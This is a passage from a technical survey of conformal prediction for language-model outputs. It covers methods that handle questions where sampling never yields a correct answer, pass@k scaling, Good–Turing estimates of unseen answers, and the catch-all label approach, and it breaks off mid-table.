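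The test counts the questions whose set contains no correct answer, then computes how likely such a low count would be if the configuration's true miss rate were α. The configuration passes if that probability is at most δ, a second number chosen by the user. Testing many configurations would raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck. To prevent this, Quach and colleagues use some of the calibration questions to order the promising configurations, test them in that order on the remaining questions, and stop at the first that fails. From those that pass, they choose the one with the best combination of small sets and few unnecessary draws.

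The chosen configuration covers at least a fraction 1 − α of new questions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration questions. Unlike split conformal prediction, this method therefore limits the risk that an unlucky choice of calibration questions leaves coverage below the target. Quach and colleagues set that limit, δ, to 0.05.

The extra confidence requires a safety margin. With 100 questions in the final test, a 90% target and δ = 0.05, a configuration passes only if at most four sets lack a correct answer. Five misses are too many because a configuration with a true miss rate of 10% would produce five or fewer about 5.8% of the time, more than the 5% that δ allows.

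If none of the samples for a calibration question is correct, the question counts as a miss under every configuration, because no choice of thresholds can add the correct answer to the set. If 30 of the 100 questions have no correct sample, even a configuration that keeps all 20 samples has 30 misses. The highest coverage target that could pass is then about 61%, although the sets cover 70% of the calibration questions.

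If no configuration passes, Conformal Language Modeling returns none, and the user must give up on the task or accept a trivial solution, such as the set of all possible outputs. Quach and colleagues explain that the method is useful only if a good answer exists and the model gives it enough probability to appear within a feasible number of draws. Otherwise, the method may fail to produce a configuration, but its coverage guarantee still holds.

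Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, summaries of news articles and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Averaged over 100 trials, the miss rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, sets scored by the probabilities of their answers were less than half as large as sets scored by the number of draws, averaged over the targets examined. They examined only targets achievable with 20 draws, because the miss rate cannot fall below the share of questions on which all 20 are wrong.

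### An infinite score for a missing answer

Conformal Language Modeling requires the probabilities of the words in each answer, which many commercial models do not provide. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, designed a method that requires only the answers. They draw a fixed number of answers for each question, typically 20 or 30, and score each distinct answer by its share of the draws. Many answers have the same share, so the score includes two more terms to separate them. One measures how widely the draws for the question are spread over different answers, and the other measures how similar an answer is to the most frequent one. Split conformal prediction then sets a single threshold on the score.

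If the correct answer to a calibration question is not among the draws, its score is infinite. With this change, no finite threshold admits an unsampled answer. The conformal theorem therefore applies directly to the set of sampled answers, which a computer can return, and every sampling failure counts as a miss.

The guarantee is useful only while the threshold stays finite. With 100 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 91st lowest score, so it becomes infinite once ten scores are infinite. In general, this happens when the share of calibration questions with infinite scores reaches roughly α.

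Su and colleagues chose different error levels for different models and datasets, explaining that models differ in how many questions they can cover. For Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, the lowest error level they report is 20%, where the sets contained 2.19 answers on average and covered 80.1% of questions. For Vicuna, a smaller model, on questions people had typed into a search engine, the lowest is 57.5%, a coverage target of only 42.5%. Measured coverage met the target in every setting they list for the method. These results support the guarantee, but they do not include the 90% target that a user might want.

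*Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) also used an infinite score. Its method, SCOPE-Gen, is meant to reduce the work of checking answers. Calibrating Conformal Language Modeling can require someone to check 20 answers to every question, which is expensive if the checker is a radiologist. With SCOPE-Gen, the checker can stop at the first correct answer.

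It achieves this by separating the procedure into three stages. The first draws answers until a score passes a threshold, the second removes answers that are too similar to others, and the third removes answers of low quality. Each stage has one threshold, which split conformal prediction sets on a separate part of the calibration data. The probability that the final set contains a correct answer is the product of three probabilities:

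- The draws include a correct answer.
- The similarity filter keeps a correct answer, given that the draws included one.
- The quality filter keeps a correct answer, given that one survived the similarity filter.

If the three stages share the permitted error equally, a 90% target requires each to succeed about 96.5% of the time, because 0.965 × 0.965 × 0.965 is about 0.9.

A calibration question with no correct answer within the maximum number of draws, usually 20, gets an infinite score in the first stage. The calibration of the two filters excludes questions whose sets contain no correct answer. This is valid because the filters' error levels apply only to sets that contain a correct answer, and the first stage has already counted the failures. If there are too many failures, Kladny and colleagues reject the calibration, which is equivalent to returning every possible text. With a 90%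 target and the allowed error split equally among the three stages, a sampling-failure rate of about 3.5% is enough to cause rejection.

Kladny and colleagues used 600 calibration examples and a 70% target, and repeated each calibration 300 times. On chest X-ray reports, SCOPE-Gen needed 4.2 checks per example where Conformal Language Modeling needed 20, and its sets averaged 7.4 reports instead of 14.4. The sampling problem remained on this task, where about 20% of SCOPE-Gen's calibrations ended in rejection, compared with 24% for Conformal Language Modeling. On TriviaQA, neither method had any calibrations rejected.

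### Assuming that a correct answer is in the sample

*ConU* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that sampling failures don't occur. The method draws ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning. An answer scores better if its cluster is large and if it resembles the answers in other large clusters. Split conformal prediction turns the scores into a threshold. The method requires every calibration question to have at least one correct sample, and its proof assumes the same of each new question.

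When the assumption holds, the usual conformal proof is valid. It guarantees that the prediction set keeps a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, but only for questions whose sample contains a correct answer.

There are reasons to accept such a guarantee. A prediction set can miss the correct answer because the model never produced it or because the selection rule discarded it, and someone comparing selection rules may want to measure only the second error. A user who knows from another source how often sampling fails to produce a correct answer can combine that rate with the guarantee. For a strong model on easy questions, the rate may be small enough to ignore. Wang, Duan and colleagues expect to find a correct answer only for problems the model can solve, and they list as a limitation the need to verify that one was sampled.

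Their appendix argues that the assumption is nearly always true, because if none of N calibration questions is a sampling failure, exchangeability limits the chance that the next question is one to 1/(N + 1). Finding no failures among N randomly drawn questions would be good evidence that failures are rare. But the method requires a calibration set without failures, and if failures are removed to meet this requirement, their absence is no evidence of how often they occur. The remaining calibration questions are also no longer exchangeable with new questions, which have not been screened.

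### What discarding failures does to coverage

Suppose 30 of 100 calibration questions have no correct sample. A researcher discards them and sets a threshold for 90% coverage on the other 70. The rank is 0.9 × 71, rounded up, so the threshold is the 64th lowest of the 70 scores. A new question has a correct sample with probability of about 0.7, and the set then keeps a correct answer with probability of about 0.9. Coverage over all questions is therefore

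0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

The sets miss 37% of questions, nearly four times the 10% the user accepted. No threshold can bring the miss rate down to 10%, because even a set of all sampled answers would cover only 70% of questions. If the researcher had kept the 30 failures and given them infinite scores, the threshold would have been infinite, and the problem would have been obvious.

The same calculation works for any sampling-failure rate f. Coverage over all questions is about (1 − f)(1 − α).

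| Sampling-failure rate | Coverage with a 90% target and failures discarded | Coverage if the set keeps every sampled answer | Coverage needed on the other questions to reach 90% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 95% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 81% | 90% | 100% |
| 15% | 76.5% | 85% | impossible |
| 30% | 63% | 70% | impossible |

If sampling rarely fails to produce a correct answer, the failures do little harm, and a stricter threshold can make up for them. At a failure rate of 10%, a set can reach the 90% coverage target only by keeping every sampled answer that might be correct. Above 10%, no set made only of sampled answers can reach the target, a limit that papers on methods from 2026 state explicitly.

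The shortfall shows up in a test only if the test questions include sampling failures. Wang, Duan and colleagues report coverage of 90.2% to 100% with a 90% target, and at least 99% with a 99% target, for seven models on four datasets. With the 99% target, coverage for Llama-2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA was 99.93%, although the model's most likely answer was correct on only 68% of questions. If the test included all questions, ten draws would have missed the correct answer on at most seven in 10,000. It seems more likely that the test also left out most or all of the sampling failures, though the paper does not explain how it treated them.

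The sets in these tests were small, averaging 2.28 answers for Llama-2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA and 1.03 for Llama-3-70B with the 90% target. If the test did leave out failures, these averages reflect how well ConU selects among samples that contain a correct answer, not how large the sets must be to cover 90% of all questions.

Wang, Duan and colleagues did not compare ConU with Su and colleagues' method, partly because, they wrote, it "cannot consistently guarantee the correctness coverage rate". The reported results give little support to this criticism, since Su and colleagues met all the targets they list. Su and colleagues' method is limited to targets that the model's samples can reach, whereas ConU can be calibrated for any target, but only because its guarantee excludes the questions that make high targets unreachable.

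### Calibrating the number of draws

A few months after ConU, *Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) replaced half of ConU's assumption with a calibration step. The paper, which shares two authors with ConU, presented TRON, a two-stage method tested mainly on questions about videos. The first stage determines how many answers to draw, and the second determines which of them to keep.

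For each calibration question, the first stage records the number of draws needed to reach a correct answer. Suppose the numbers for nine questions are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 12. With α = 0.2, the rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the method takes the eighth lowest number and draws five answers to every new question. At least one of the five is correct with probability at least 0.8. TRON therefore guarantees a correct sample for a chosen share of new questions, whereas ConU assumes that a new question has one.

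The second stage sets a threshold on how often an answer must occur among the draws, with its own error level β. The set contains a correct answer if both stages succeed, so the overall error is at most 1 − (1 − α)(1 − β). With both levels at 0.1, the limit is 19%, and the measured error for four open models on a multiple-choice video benchmark was between 17.7% and 18.1%.

TRON still requires a correct sample for every calibration question, and Wang, Geng and colleagues give no rule for questions that the model never answers correctly. Suppose we add one such question to the nine-question example. If the researcher records its number of draws as infinite, the rank becomes 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, and the method draws 12 answers to each new question. If the researcher drops it, the method draws only five. The first stage therefore gives a valid guarantee for all questions only if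 the researcher keeps the ones that the model never answers correctly in the calibration set.

How much this matters depends on the task. Two of the four video datasets were multiple-choice. A model choosing at random among a few options will soon pick the correct one, but in free text it may never produce the correct answer. In a side experiment on multiple-choice exam questions, Wang, Geng and colleagues kept only questions with a correct answer among five draws, to match the conditions of earlier work, so the set sizes they report there apply only to such questions.

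### Predicting which questions will fail

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, March 2025) introduced Generative Prediction Sets, a method that keeps the failures without letting them distort the threshold for every other question. It also counts the draws needed to reach a correct answer, but it adapts the number to each question.

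The method needs a predictor, trained on separate questions, that uses only the question to estimate the probability p that one draw is correct. The formula ln α / ln(1 − p) converts this estimate into a predicted number of draws. Each calibration question's score is the number of draws it needed beyond the predicted number, or zero if it needed no more than predicted. If no answer within the sampling budget is correct, the method records the number needed as the budget plus one. Shahrokhi and colleagues used a budget of 25, so a failure counts as 26 draws.

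The table shows the scores for three predictions with α = 0.1.

| Predicted probability that one draw is correct | Predicted number of draws | Score if the third draw is the first correct one | Score if none of 25 draws is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

A failure produces a high score only if the predictor overestimated the chance of success. If the predictor correctly gave the question almost no chance of success, the score is zero and the failure does not raise the threshold.

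For a new question, the method adds the threshold to the predicted number of draws. If the threshold is 4, a question with a predicted probability of 0.5 gets eight draws, and the prediction set contains all the distinct answers among them. A question with a predicted probability of 0.1 would need 26 draws, which exceeds the budget, so the method *abstains*, meaning it returns no usable set. It can abstain before drawing any answers. Conformal Language Modeling, by contrast, uses the same configuration for every question, or abstains on all of them if it finds no configuration.

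Formally, abstaining means returning the set of all possible texts, which always contains a correct answer. The guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − α, the method either abstains or returns a set with a correct answer. Because a method that abstained on every question would meet this guarantee, Shahrokhi and colleagues also report the share of all questions that receive a usable set with a correct answer.

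On MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o mini produced a correct answer within 25 draws on about 85% of problems, so no method could cover 90% of them without abstaining on some. Conformal Language Modeling abstained on every problem until the error level reached 20%, and on some until it reached 25%. It needed a higher error level than the 15% failure rate alone would require, partly because its rejection rules sometimes discard correct answers.

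With an error level near 10%, Generative Prediction Sets gave a usable set containing a correct answer for at least 45% of questions on MATH, TriviaQA and a set of school mathematics problems. A large part of the nominal 90% coverage therefore came from abstaining. These results used the better of two predictors, which relied on the internal activity of Phi-2, a small open model, as it read the question. That predictor lost its advantage on a set of programming tasks, probably because it had only 150 training examples there.

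The predictor learns from graded answers to other questions, so it does not depend on disagreement among the sampled answers. It could flag a type of question on which the model keeps repeating one wrong answer, if the training questions include enough of that type.

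## 2024 and 2025: measuring how many answers go unseen

Researchers who were not building prediction sets also measured how often a model produces a correct answer within a given number of draws. Some drew 10,000 answers per question and checked every one. Other researchers tried to estimate from about ten answers how many different answers a model could still give.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

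In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This share is usually called *pass@k*. They also call it coverage, though it involves no prediction set, and Azizi calls it matchability. It equals one minus the sampling-failure rate for k draws.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers per problem and see whether any is correct, but this wastes information. Brown and colleagues instead draw a larger number N, count the C correct answers, and compute the chance that k answers picked at random from the N are all wrong:

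C(N − C, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. If two of ten answers are correct, five random picks miss both 22% of the time. The average over all problems estimates the sampling-failure rate at k draws.

Models solved more problems when given more attempts. On MATH, the collection of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% within 100 attempts and 98.4% within 10,000. Increasing the number of attempts from one to 10,000 raised the share solved by Pythia-160M, a tiny model, from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, and the share solved by Gemma-2B from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks.

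However, a correct answer that turns up a few times in 10,000 attempts is hard to pick out. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MATH only from 40.5% to 41.4% with the best of three common selection methods. Prediction sets have a similar problem if they score each answer by its share of the draws, because a threshold low enough to admit a correct answer seen three times in 10,000 also admits every wrong answer seen at least that often.

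### Why failures die out slowly

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially in k. The average of this chance over many problems shrinks more slowly, because the problems still unsolved are increasingly those with very small p.

If the success rates p are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average chance that k attempts all fail is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). The Beta(½, ½) distribution also has an average success rate of 50%, but it puts more problems near 0 and near 1. Its average chance of k failures in k attempts is C(2k, k)/4^k, or roughly 1/√(πk). The table compares these two distributions with a set of identical problems and a set that includes some impossible ones.

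| Attempts | Every problem has p = 0.5 | Uniform spread | Beta(½, ½) spread | 10% of problems have p = 0, the rest are uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 5.6% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 10.1% |

Halving the failure rate takes about twice as many attempts with the uniform spread and four times as many with the Beta(½, ½) spread.

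Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a general rule. If the density of success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, the average failure rate after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b), and under mild conditions the converse also holds. The exponent b is 1 for the uniform distribution and ½ for Beta(½, ½). In Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, but the average followed a power law. The success rates were concentrated near zero, as the rule requires.

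The theorem means that success on easy problems gives almost no information about performance with many attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes spending most attempts on the hardest problems, then fitting a Beta distribution to the results and extrapolating from it.

### A floor that more draws cannot lower

The failure rate in the last column of the table never drops below 10%, because more attempts can't solve a problem with a success rate of zero. This column and the Beta(½, ½) column differ by less than a percentage point after ten attempts, but by a factor of more than five after 1,000.

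In real data, models sometimes appear to have no chance of solving a problem. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts per problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) counts 87 of 140 such problems that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved. But 10,000 failures do not prove that the success rate p is zero, since a model with a 0.03% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail that many times in a row about 5% of the time.

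With fewer attempts, zeros are much less reliable evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) selected problems that a model had got wrong in all of 128 attempts, then made 128 fresh attempts at each. The second batch solved about 19.5% of them. It would have solved about 50% under the uniform spread and about 29% under Beta(½, ½). The observed 19.5% could mean that about 60% of the selected problems really are impossible for the model and the rest follow the uniform spread. It fits equally well with no impossible problems and an exponent b of about 0.31.

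Singh and Singh show that this ambiguity is general. With n attempts per problem, the counts of successes determine the failure rate for any number of attempts up to n, but in general not beyond it, even with unlimited problems. If a model fails 20% of problems on all ten attempts, its failure rate at 100 attempts could be as high as 20%, if those problems are impossible for it, or as low as one in ten million, if all problems are equally hard. The full success counts narrow this range, though sometimes not by much. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 2,612. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty shrank to about 3%.

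A fitted curve fills this gap with an assumption. In three of Singh and Singh's four test cases, a Beta forecast was somewhat too high. In the fourth, on school mathematics problems, it was too low by a factor of at least 85 under one way of setting the reference rates. The model solved one problem in that set only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time, a pattern that no smooth Beta curve can match.

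Grading errors can also account for part of a floor. The only school mathematics problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved in Brown and colleagues' tests had a wrong reference answer. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the official tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. In calibration data for a prediction set, such an error looks the same as a failure to sample a correct answer.

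More recent models show the same pattern of fast early gains followed by slow ones. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. One run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%, with the last 16 adding only 1.5 percentage points. Epoch AI then tried ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each and solved none. For any one problem, 100 failures rule out success rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. In the article's example, a model gets each of a problem's ten steps right half the time, so its success rate is 1 in 1,024 and it needs 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once.

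GPT-5.4, a newer model, does better but still leaves many problems unsolved. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs on the benchmark's hardest tier together solved only 38% of the problems. A single run of the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro also solved 38%.

Failure rates are lower on easier tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer terminal, with 32 attempts at each task. For GLM-5.2, a large model, the share of tasks without a success fell from 27% after one attempt to 8% after 32. For Tmax-9B, a small model, it fell from 45% to 16%. The type of task can matter even more than the model's size. In an arithmetic experiment, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) found that every model solved every ordinary addition problem within 32 attempts, at every number length tested. For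 multiplication in base 7, an average of 40% of problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts.

### Correcting an uncertainty score for unseen answers

Pass@k can be measured only when the correct answers are known, but an uncertainty score can be calculated from the samples alone. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to measure disagreement, is calculated from the answer clusters in the sample. It leaves out any clusters the sample missed, so it is too low on average when the sample is small. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) correct for this underestimate with methods from ecology in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

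They first estimate the number of different meanings a model could give in response to a question. If n draws fall into k clusters, f₁ of them singletons, the Good–Turing estimate puts the seen share of the probability at 1 − f₁/n. Dividing k by this share gives

estimated number of meanings = kn / (n − f₁).

For the ten-draw sample with clusters of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the formula gives 50/7, or about 7.1 meanings. The distribution in the earlier Good–Turing example has 23. The formula uses the share of probability covered by the sample as the share of meanings covered, which is right only if all meanings are about equally likely. When a few answers dominate, its estimate is far too low.

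The entropy correction that the statisticians Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen proposed in 2003 works better. It multiplies each cluster's share of the draws by the seen share of the probability, here 0.7. It then divides each cluster's contribution to the entropy by the chance that n draws would include such a cluster. This gives rare clusters more weight, to account for similar ones that the sample missed. In the ten-draw example, the correction raises the entropy from 1.36 to 1.81, and the true value for the worked distribution is 1.82. The two values are this close only by luck. If the model had the probabilities first assigned to this sample, with 28 other answers sharing the remaining 0.28, the true value would be 2.47.

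The Good–Turing formula divides by zero when all the answers differ, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a softer count of meanings. The softer count uses the estimated probabilities that the answers entail one another instead of a yes-or-no grouping. Their hybrid takes the larger of the two counts, or the softer one if all the answers differ.

The tests of the estimators covered five models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. A value computed from 100 answers stood in for the true entropy. With ten answers, the hybrid correction had the lowest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On biomedical questions, it reduced the error from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8. It failed badly on three questions to which the model gave only two different answers in 100 draws. Both appeared in the first ten, and the rarer one led the method to estimate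 that many others remained unseen.

A more accurate entropy estimate is not necessarily better at detecting errors. McCabe and colleagues also ranked eleven scores by how well they separated wrong answers from right ones.

| Score | Corrects for unseen answers? | 95% interval for its rank among eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters in the sample | no | 7 to 11 |
| Number of meanings, Good–Turing | yes | 7 to 11 |
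| Number of meanings, softer count | no | 1 to 3 |
| Number of meanings, hybrid | yes | 1 to 4 |
| Entropy, uncorrected | no | 7 to 11 |
| Entropy, Chao–Shen | yes | 7 to 11 |
| Entropy, hybrid | yes | 4 to 5 |

The Good–Turing correction on its own made no detectable difference to either the number of clusters or the entropy. The softer count did very well without any correction for unseen answers. So the hybrid probably finds errors better because it measures similarity between answers more finely, not because it estimates what the sample missed. The test was also about whether the model's best single answer was wrong, not whether all ten samples were.

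### What one misjudged paraphrase does

Every estimate based on singletons depends on how texts are grouped into clusters. The table shows how a single grouping error changes the estimates for the ten-draw sample, in which A occurs five times, B twice, and C, D and E once each.

| Grouping | Singletons | Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass | Estimated number of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 0.3 | 7.1 |
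| One rewording of A stands alone | 4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| The two wordings of B stand apart | 5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| C joins A by mistake | 2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| C and D form one cluster by mistake | 1 | 0.1 | 4.4 |

One wrong grouping decision changes the estimated missing mass by 0.1 or 0.2. Each error has less effect in a larger sample, but a larger sample also contains more rewordings to misjudge. If 5% of a model's answers are worded so unusually that the grouping never merges them with any others, the estimate will stay at 0.05 or above however many answers the researcher draws.

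Errors of this size are realistic. McCabe and colleagues compared several grouping methods with a person's judgement on 100 GPT-4o mini answers to each of 131 short questions. On questions where the person saw only one meaning, the method they adopted separated 11% of pairs of answers, and one alternative separated 40%. If each answer split off in this way stood alone, five or six false singletons in 100 answers would account for the 11%. The Good–Turing estimate would then be 0.05 or 0.06 in a sample with no real singletons.

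McCabe and colleagues point out that such splits raise the estimated entropy, whereas the small sample lowers it. The two errors can partly cancel in an uncorrected score. Correcting only for the small sample leaves the splitting error in place, and can enlarge it because the correction relies on singletons.

### Theorems a model has not yet named

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the clustering problem by choosing items with standard names. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 mathematical theorems. They discarded names they could not find in reference sources such as Wikipedia, and counted two names as the same theorem if they led to the same web page. They used the numbers of theorems seen once, twice and so on to estimate how many more would appear in 100 times as many requests.

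Their estimator is a damped form of Good and Toulmin's alternating series. For 20 more draws after the ten-draw sample, damping the series and cutting it off after six terms lowers the prediction from 34 new answers to 3.4. The expected number under the worked example's distribution is 3.3.

The estimates ranked some models differently than the observed counts did. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). Gemini 1.5 Flash named 100 theorems, less than a fifth of its estimated total of 515.

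Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, while the published totals extrapolate by a factor of 100. At that factor, with six terms, each singleton adds 5.8 unseen items to the estimate and each doubleton subtracts 14.3, so wrongly splitting one doubleton into two singletons would add about 26. Matching names to web pages makes such splits rare for theorems. In a separate test on open-ended questions, Li and colleagues had to group answers by similarity, as the methods for prediction sets do.

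Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature all increased both the observed and the estimated number of theorems. The estimates therefore describe a model's answers to one prompt at one setting, as does the missing mass.

Together, the unseen theorems have very little probability. GPT-4o's 30,000 lists had room for 600,000 names. Even if all 702 theorems had occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate would be 702/600,000, or about 0.12%. The 487 theorems that GPT-4o supposedly could name but did not would therefore have a combined probability of roughly 0.12% at most.

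### Singletons in the training data

Kalai and Vempala also use the Good–Turing estimate, but to explain why language models make things up. They count facts that appear exactly once in the model's training text, rather than sampling answers from the model repeatedly.

| | Repeated answers to one question | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| The sample | answers from the model | statements in the training text |
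| A singleton | an answer that occurs once | a fact that occurs once |
| The missing mass | probability of answers not yet drawn | probability of facts absent from the text |
| What the estimate describes | one question | a whole class of facts |

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could infer from other facts. Suppose error-free training data omit facts that account for 20% of such statements in the world. A calibrated model, in their sense, gives about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in the data. Nothing in the data distinguishes the true statements among these from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. Since the share of singletons estimates the missing 20%, it is also an approximate lower bound on the rate of false statements. The argument gives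 no reason to expect errors about facts that occur several times in the data.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With N training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

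where δ measures miscalibration. Take birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0. With ten million examples, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.042, or about 15%. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound is of no use.

The result applies to *base models*, which have had only their initial training on text. Further training can reduce false statements but worsen calibration. The bound is on the average error over a class of questions, so it cannot show which birthdays a model gets wrong.

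Rare facts in the training data sometimes lead to singletons among the answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass for that sample is 1, which correctly suggests that the answer may be missing. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. If each number came up at least twice, the sample has no singletons and the estimated missing mass is zero, even though the correct answer never appeared.

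## 2025: a catch-all label for every unsampled answer

When sampling often missed the correct answer, the first methods for building prediction sets produced no sets for the task, abstained on some questions, or limited their guarantee to questions the model could answer. In June 2025, Noorani and colleagues proposed adding one element to the answers a set can include. This *catch-all label*, written EE for "Everything Else", stands for every answer the model did not produce for the question. If ten draws give answers A to E, the set can contain any of these five, the label, or both.

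With the label, one candidate always represents the correct answer: the answer's own cluster if the model produced it, and the label otherwise. Split conformal prediction can then meet any coverage target, as it can for an image classifier with a fixed list of classes. The guarantee is for *augmented coverage*, which counts a question as covered if the set contains the correct answer, or if the sample omits that answer and the set contains the label.

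Noorani and colleagues named their method Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ). A query oracle is a model that returns one sampled answer at a time but not its probabilities. CPQ also determines how many answers to draw for each question, but its rule for building prediction sets works with any number.

### The price of a label

A set that contains the label and all the sampled answers includes every possible text, so it is always right and rules nothing out. CPQ therefore penalises the label. It looks for the rule that minimises the average of

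λ × (1 if the set contains the label, 0 if not) + number of sampled answers in the set,

while keeping augmented coverage at 1 − α or higher. The number λ is the price of a label, measured in sampled answers. Noorani and colleagues are interested in very large values of λ. The best rule then has the lowest possible *catch-all rate*, which is the share of sets that include the label, and set size only decides between rules with the same rate.

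They reason that a long list without the label gives a user more information than a short list with it, because the label could stand for any text the model did not produce. Some users might penalize the label less. For example, a radiologist who has to check each candidate report by hand may prefer two reports and a label to forty reports without one.

### Ranking by probability per unit of cost

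To derive the best rule, Noorani and colleagues assume that p(y | x), the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, is also the probability that y is correct. Under this assumption, including a sampled answer in the set raises the chance of covering the correct answer by p(y | x) and adds a penalty of 1. Including the catch-all label raises that chance by the missing mass m(x) and adds a penalty of λ.

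The task is to include a total probability of 1 − α, averaged over questions, with the smallest penalty. The best rule includes every element whose ratio of probability to penalty is above a cut-off shared by all questions. If a rule included an element with a lower ratio and left out one with a higher ratio, swapping equal amounts of probability between the two would keep the coverage the same and reduce the penalty. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson used this kind of ranking to find the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms, and the proof for CPQ relies on their result.

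The swap may involve only part of an element, so the proof first lets a rule include an element with any probability between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear programme. It then shows that the best solution needs only the probabilities 0 and 1, assuming that no two elements tie exactly at the cut-off.

The ten-draw sample shows how the ranking depends on λ. In the worked example, A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, D and E have 0.01 each, and the missing mass is 0.18.

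| Element | Probability | Probability per unit of cost, λ = 10 | Probability per unit of cost, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D, E | 0.01 each | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Label | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

At λ = 10, the label ranks ahead of D and E. It ranks last once λ exceeds 0.18/0.01 = 18. The label ranks last on every question only if λ exceeds m(x)/p(y | x) for every question x and every sampled answer y. The theorem requires only that λ be "sufficiently large", but no finite value is large enough if the probabilities of sampled answers come arbitrarily close to zero.

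When the label comes last everywhere, the following scores reproduce the ranking, with lower scores for better purchases:

- 1 − p(y | x) for a sampled answer
- 2 − m(x) for the label.

In the example, A scores 0.5, B 0.8, C 0.9, D and E 0.99, and the catch-all label 1.82. Sampled answers always score between 0 and 1, and the label between 1 and 2, so the value of λ no longer matters.

For a given coverage target, CPQ applies one threshold to all questions. If the threshold is below 1, CPQ selects among the sampled answers and never uses the catch-all label. If it is above 1, CPQ keeps every sampled answer to every question and adds the label where the missing mass is large enough.

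The optimality result depends on the assumption about the model's distribution, which is false for real models, but part of the argument holds without that assumption. If h(x) is the real chance that the sample for question x omits the correct answer, then by the same swapping argument, labels should go to the questions with the largest h(x). CPQ uses the missing mass as a stand-in for h(x), which works to the extent that the two rise and fall together.

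### Calibration with estimated scores

The real probabilities are unknown, so CPQ estimates the scores from the sample. To score the catch-all label, it uses the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. To score the sampled answers, the published algorithm of Noorani and colleagues uses Good's formula for answers seen r times, which gives A and B zero probability in the ten-draw sample. In their experiments, they used a safer estimate, multiplying each answer's share of the draws by one minus the estimated missing mass.

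| Element | Share of the draws | Score with Good's formula | Score with scaled shares |
|---|---|---|---|
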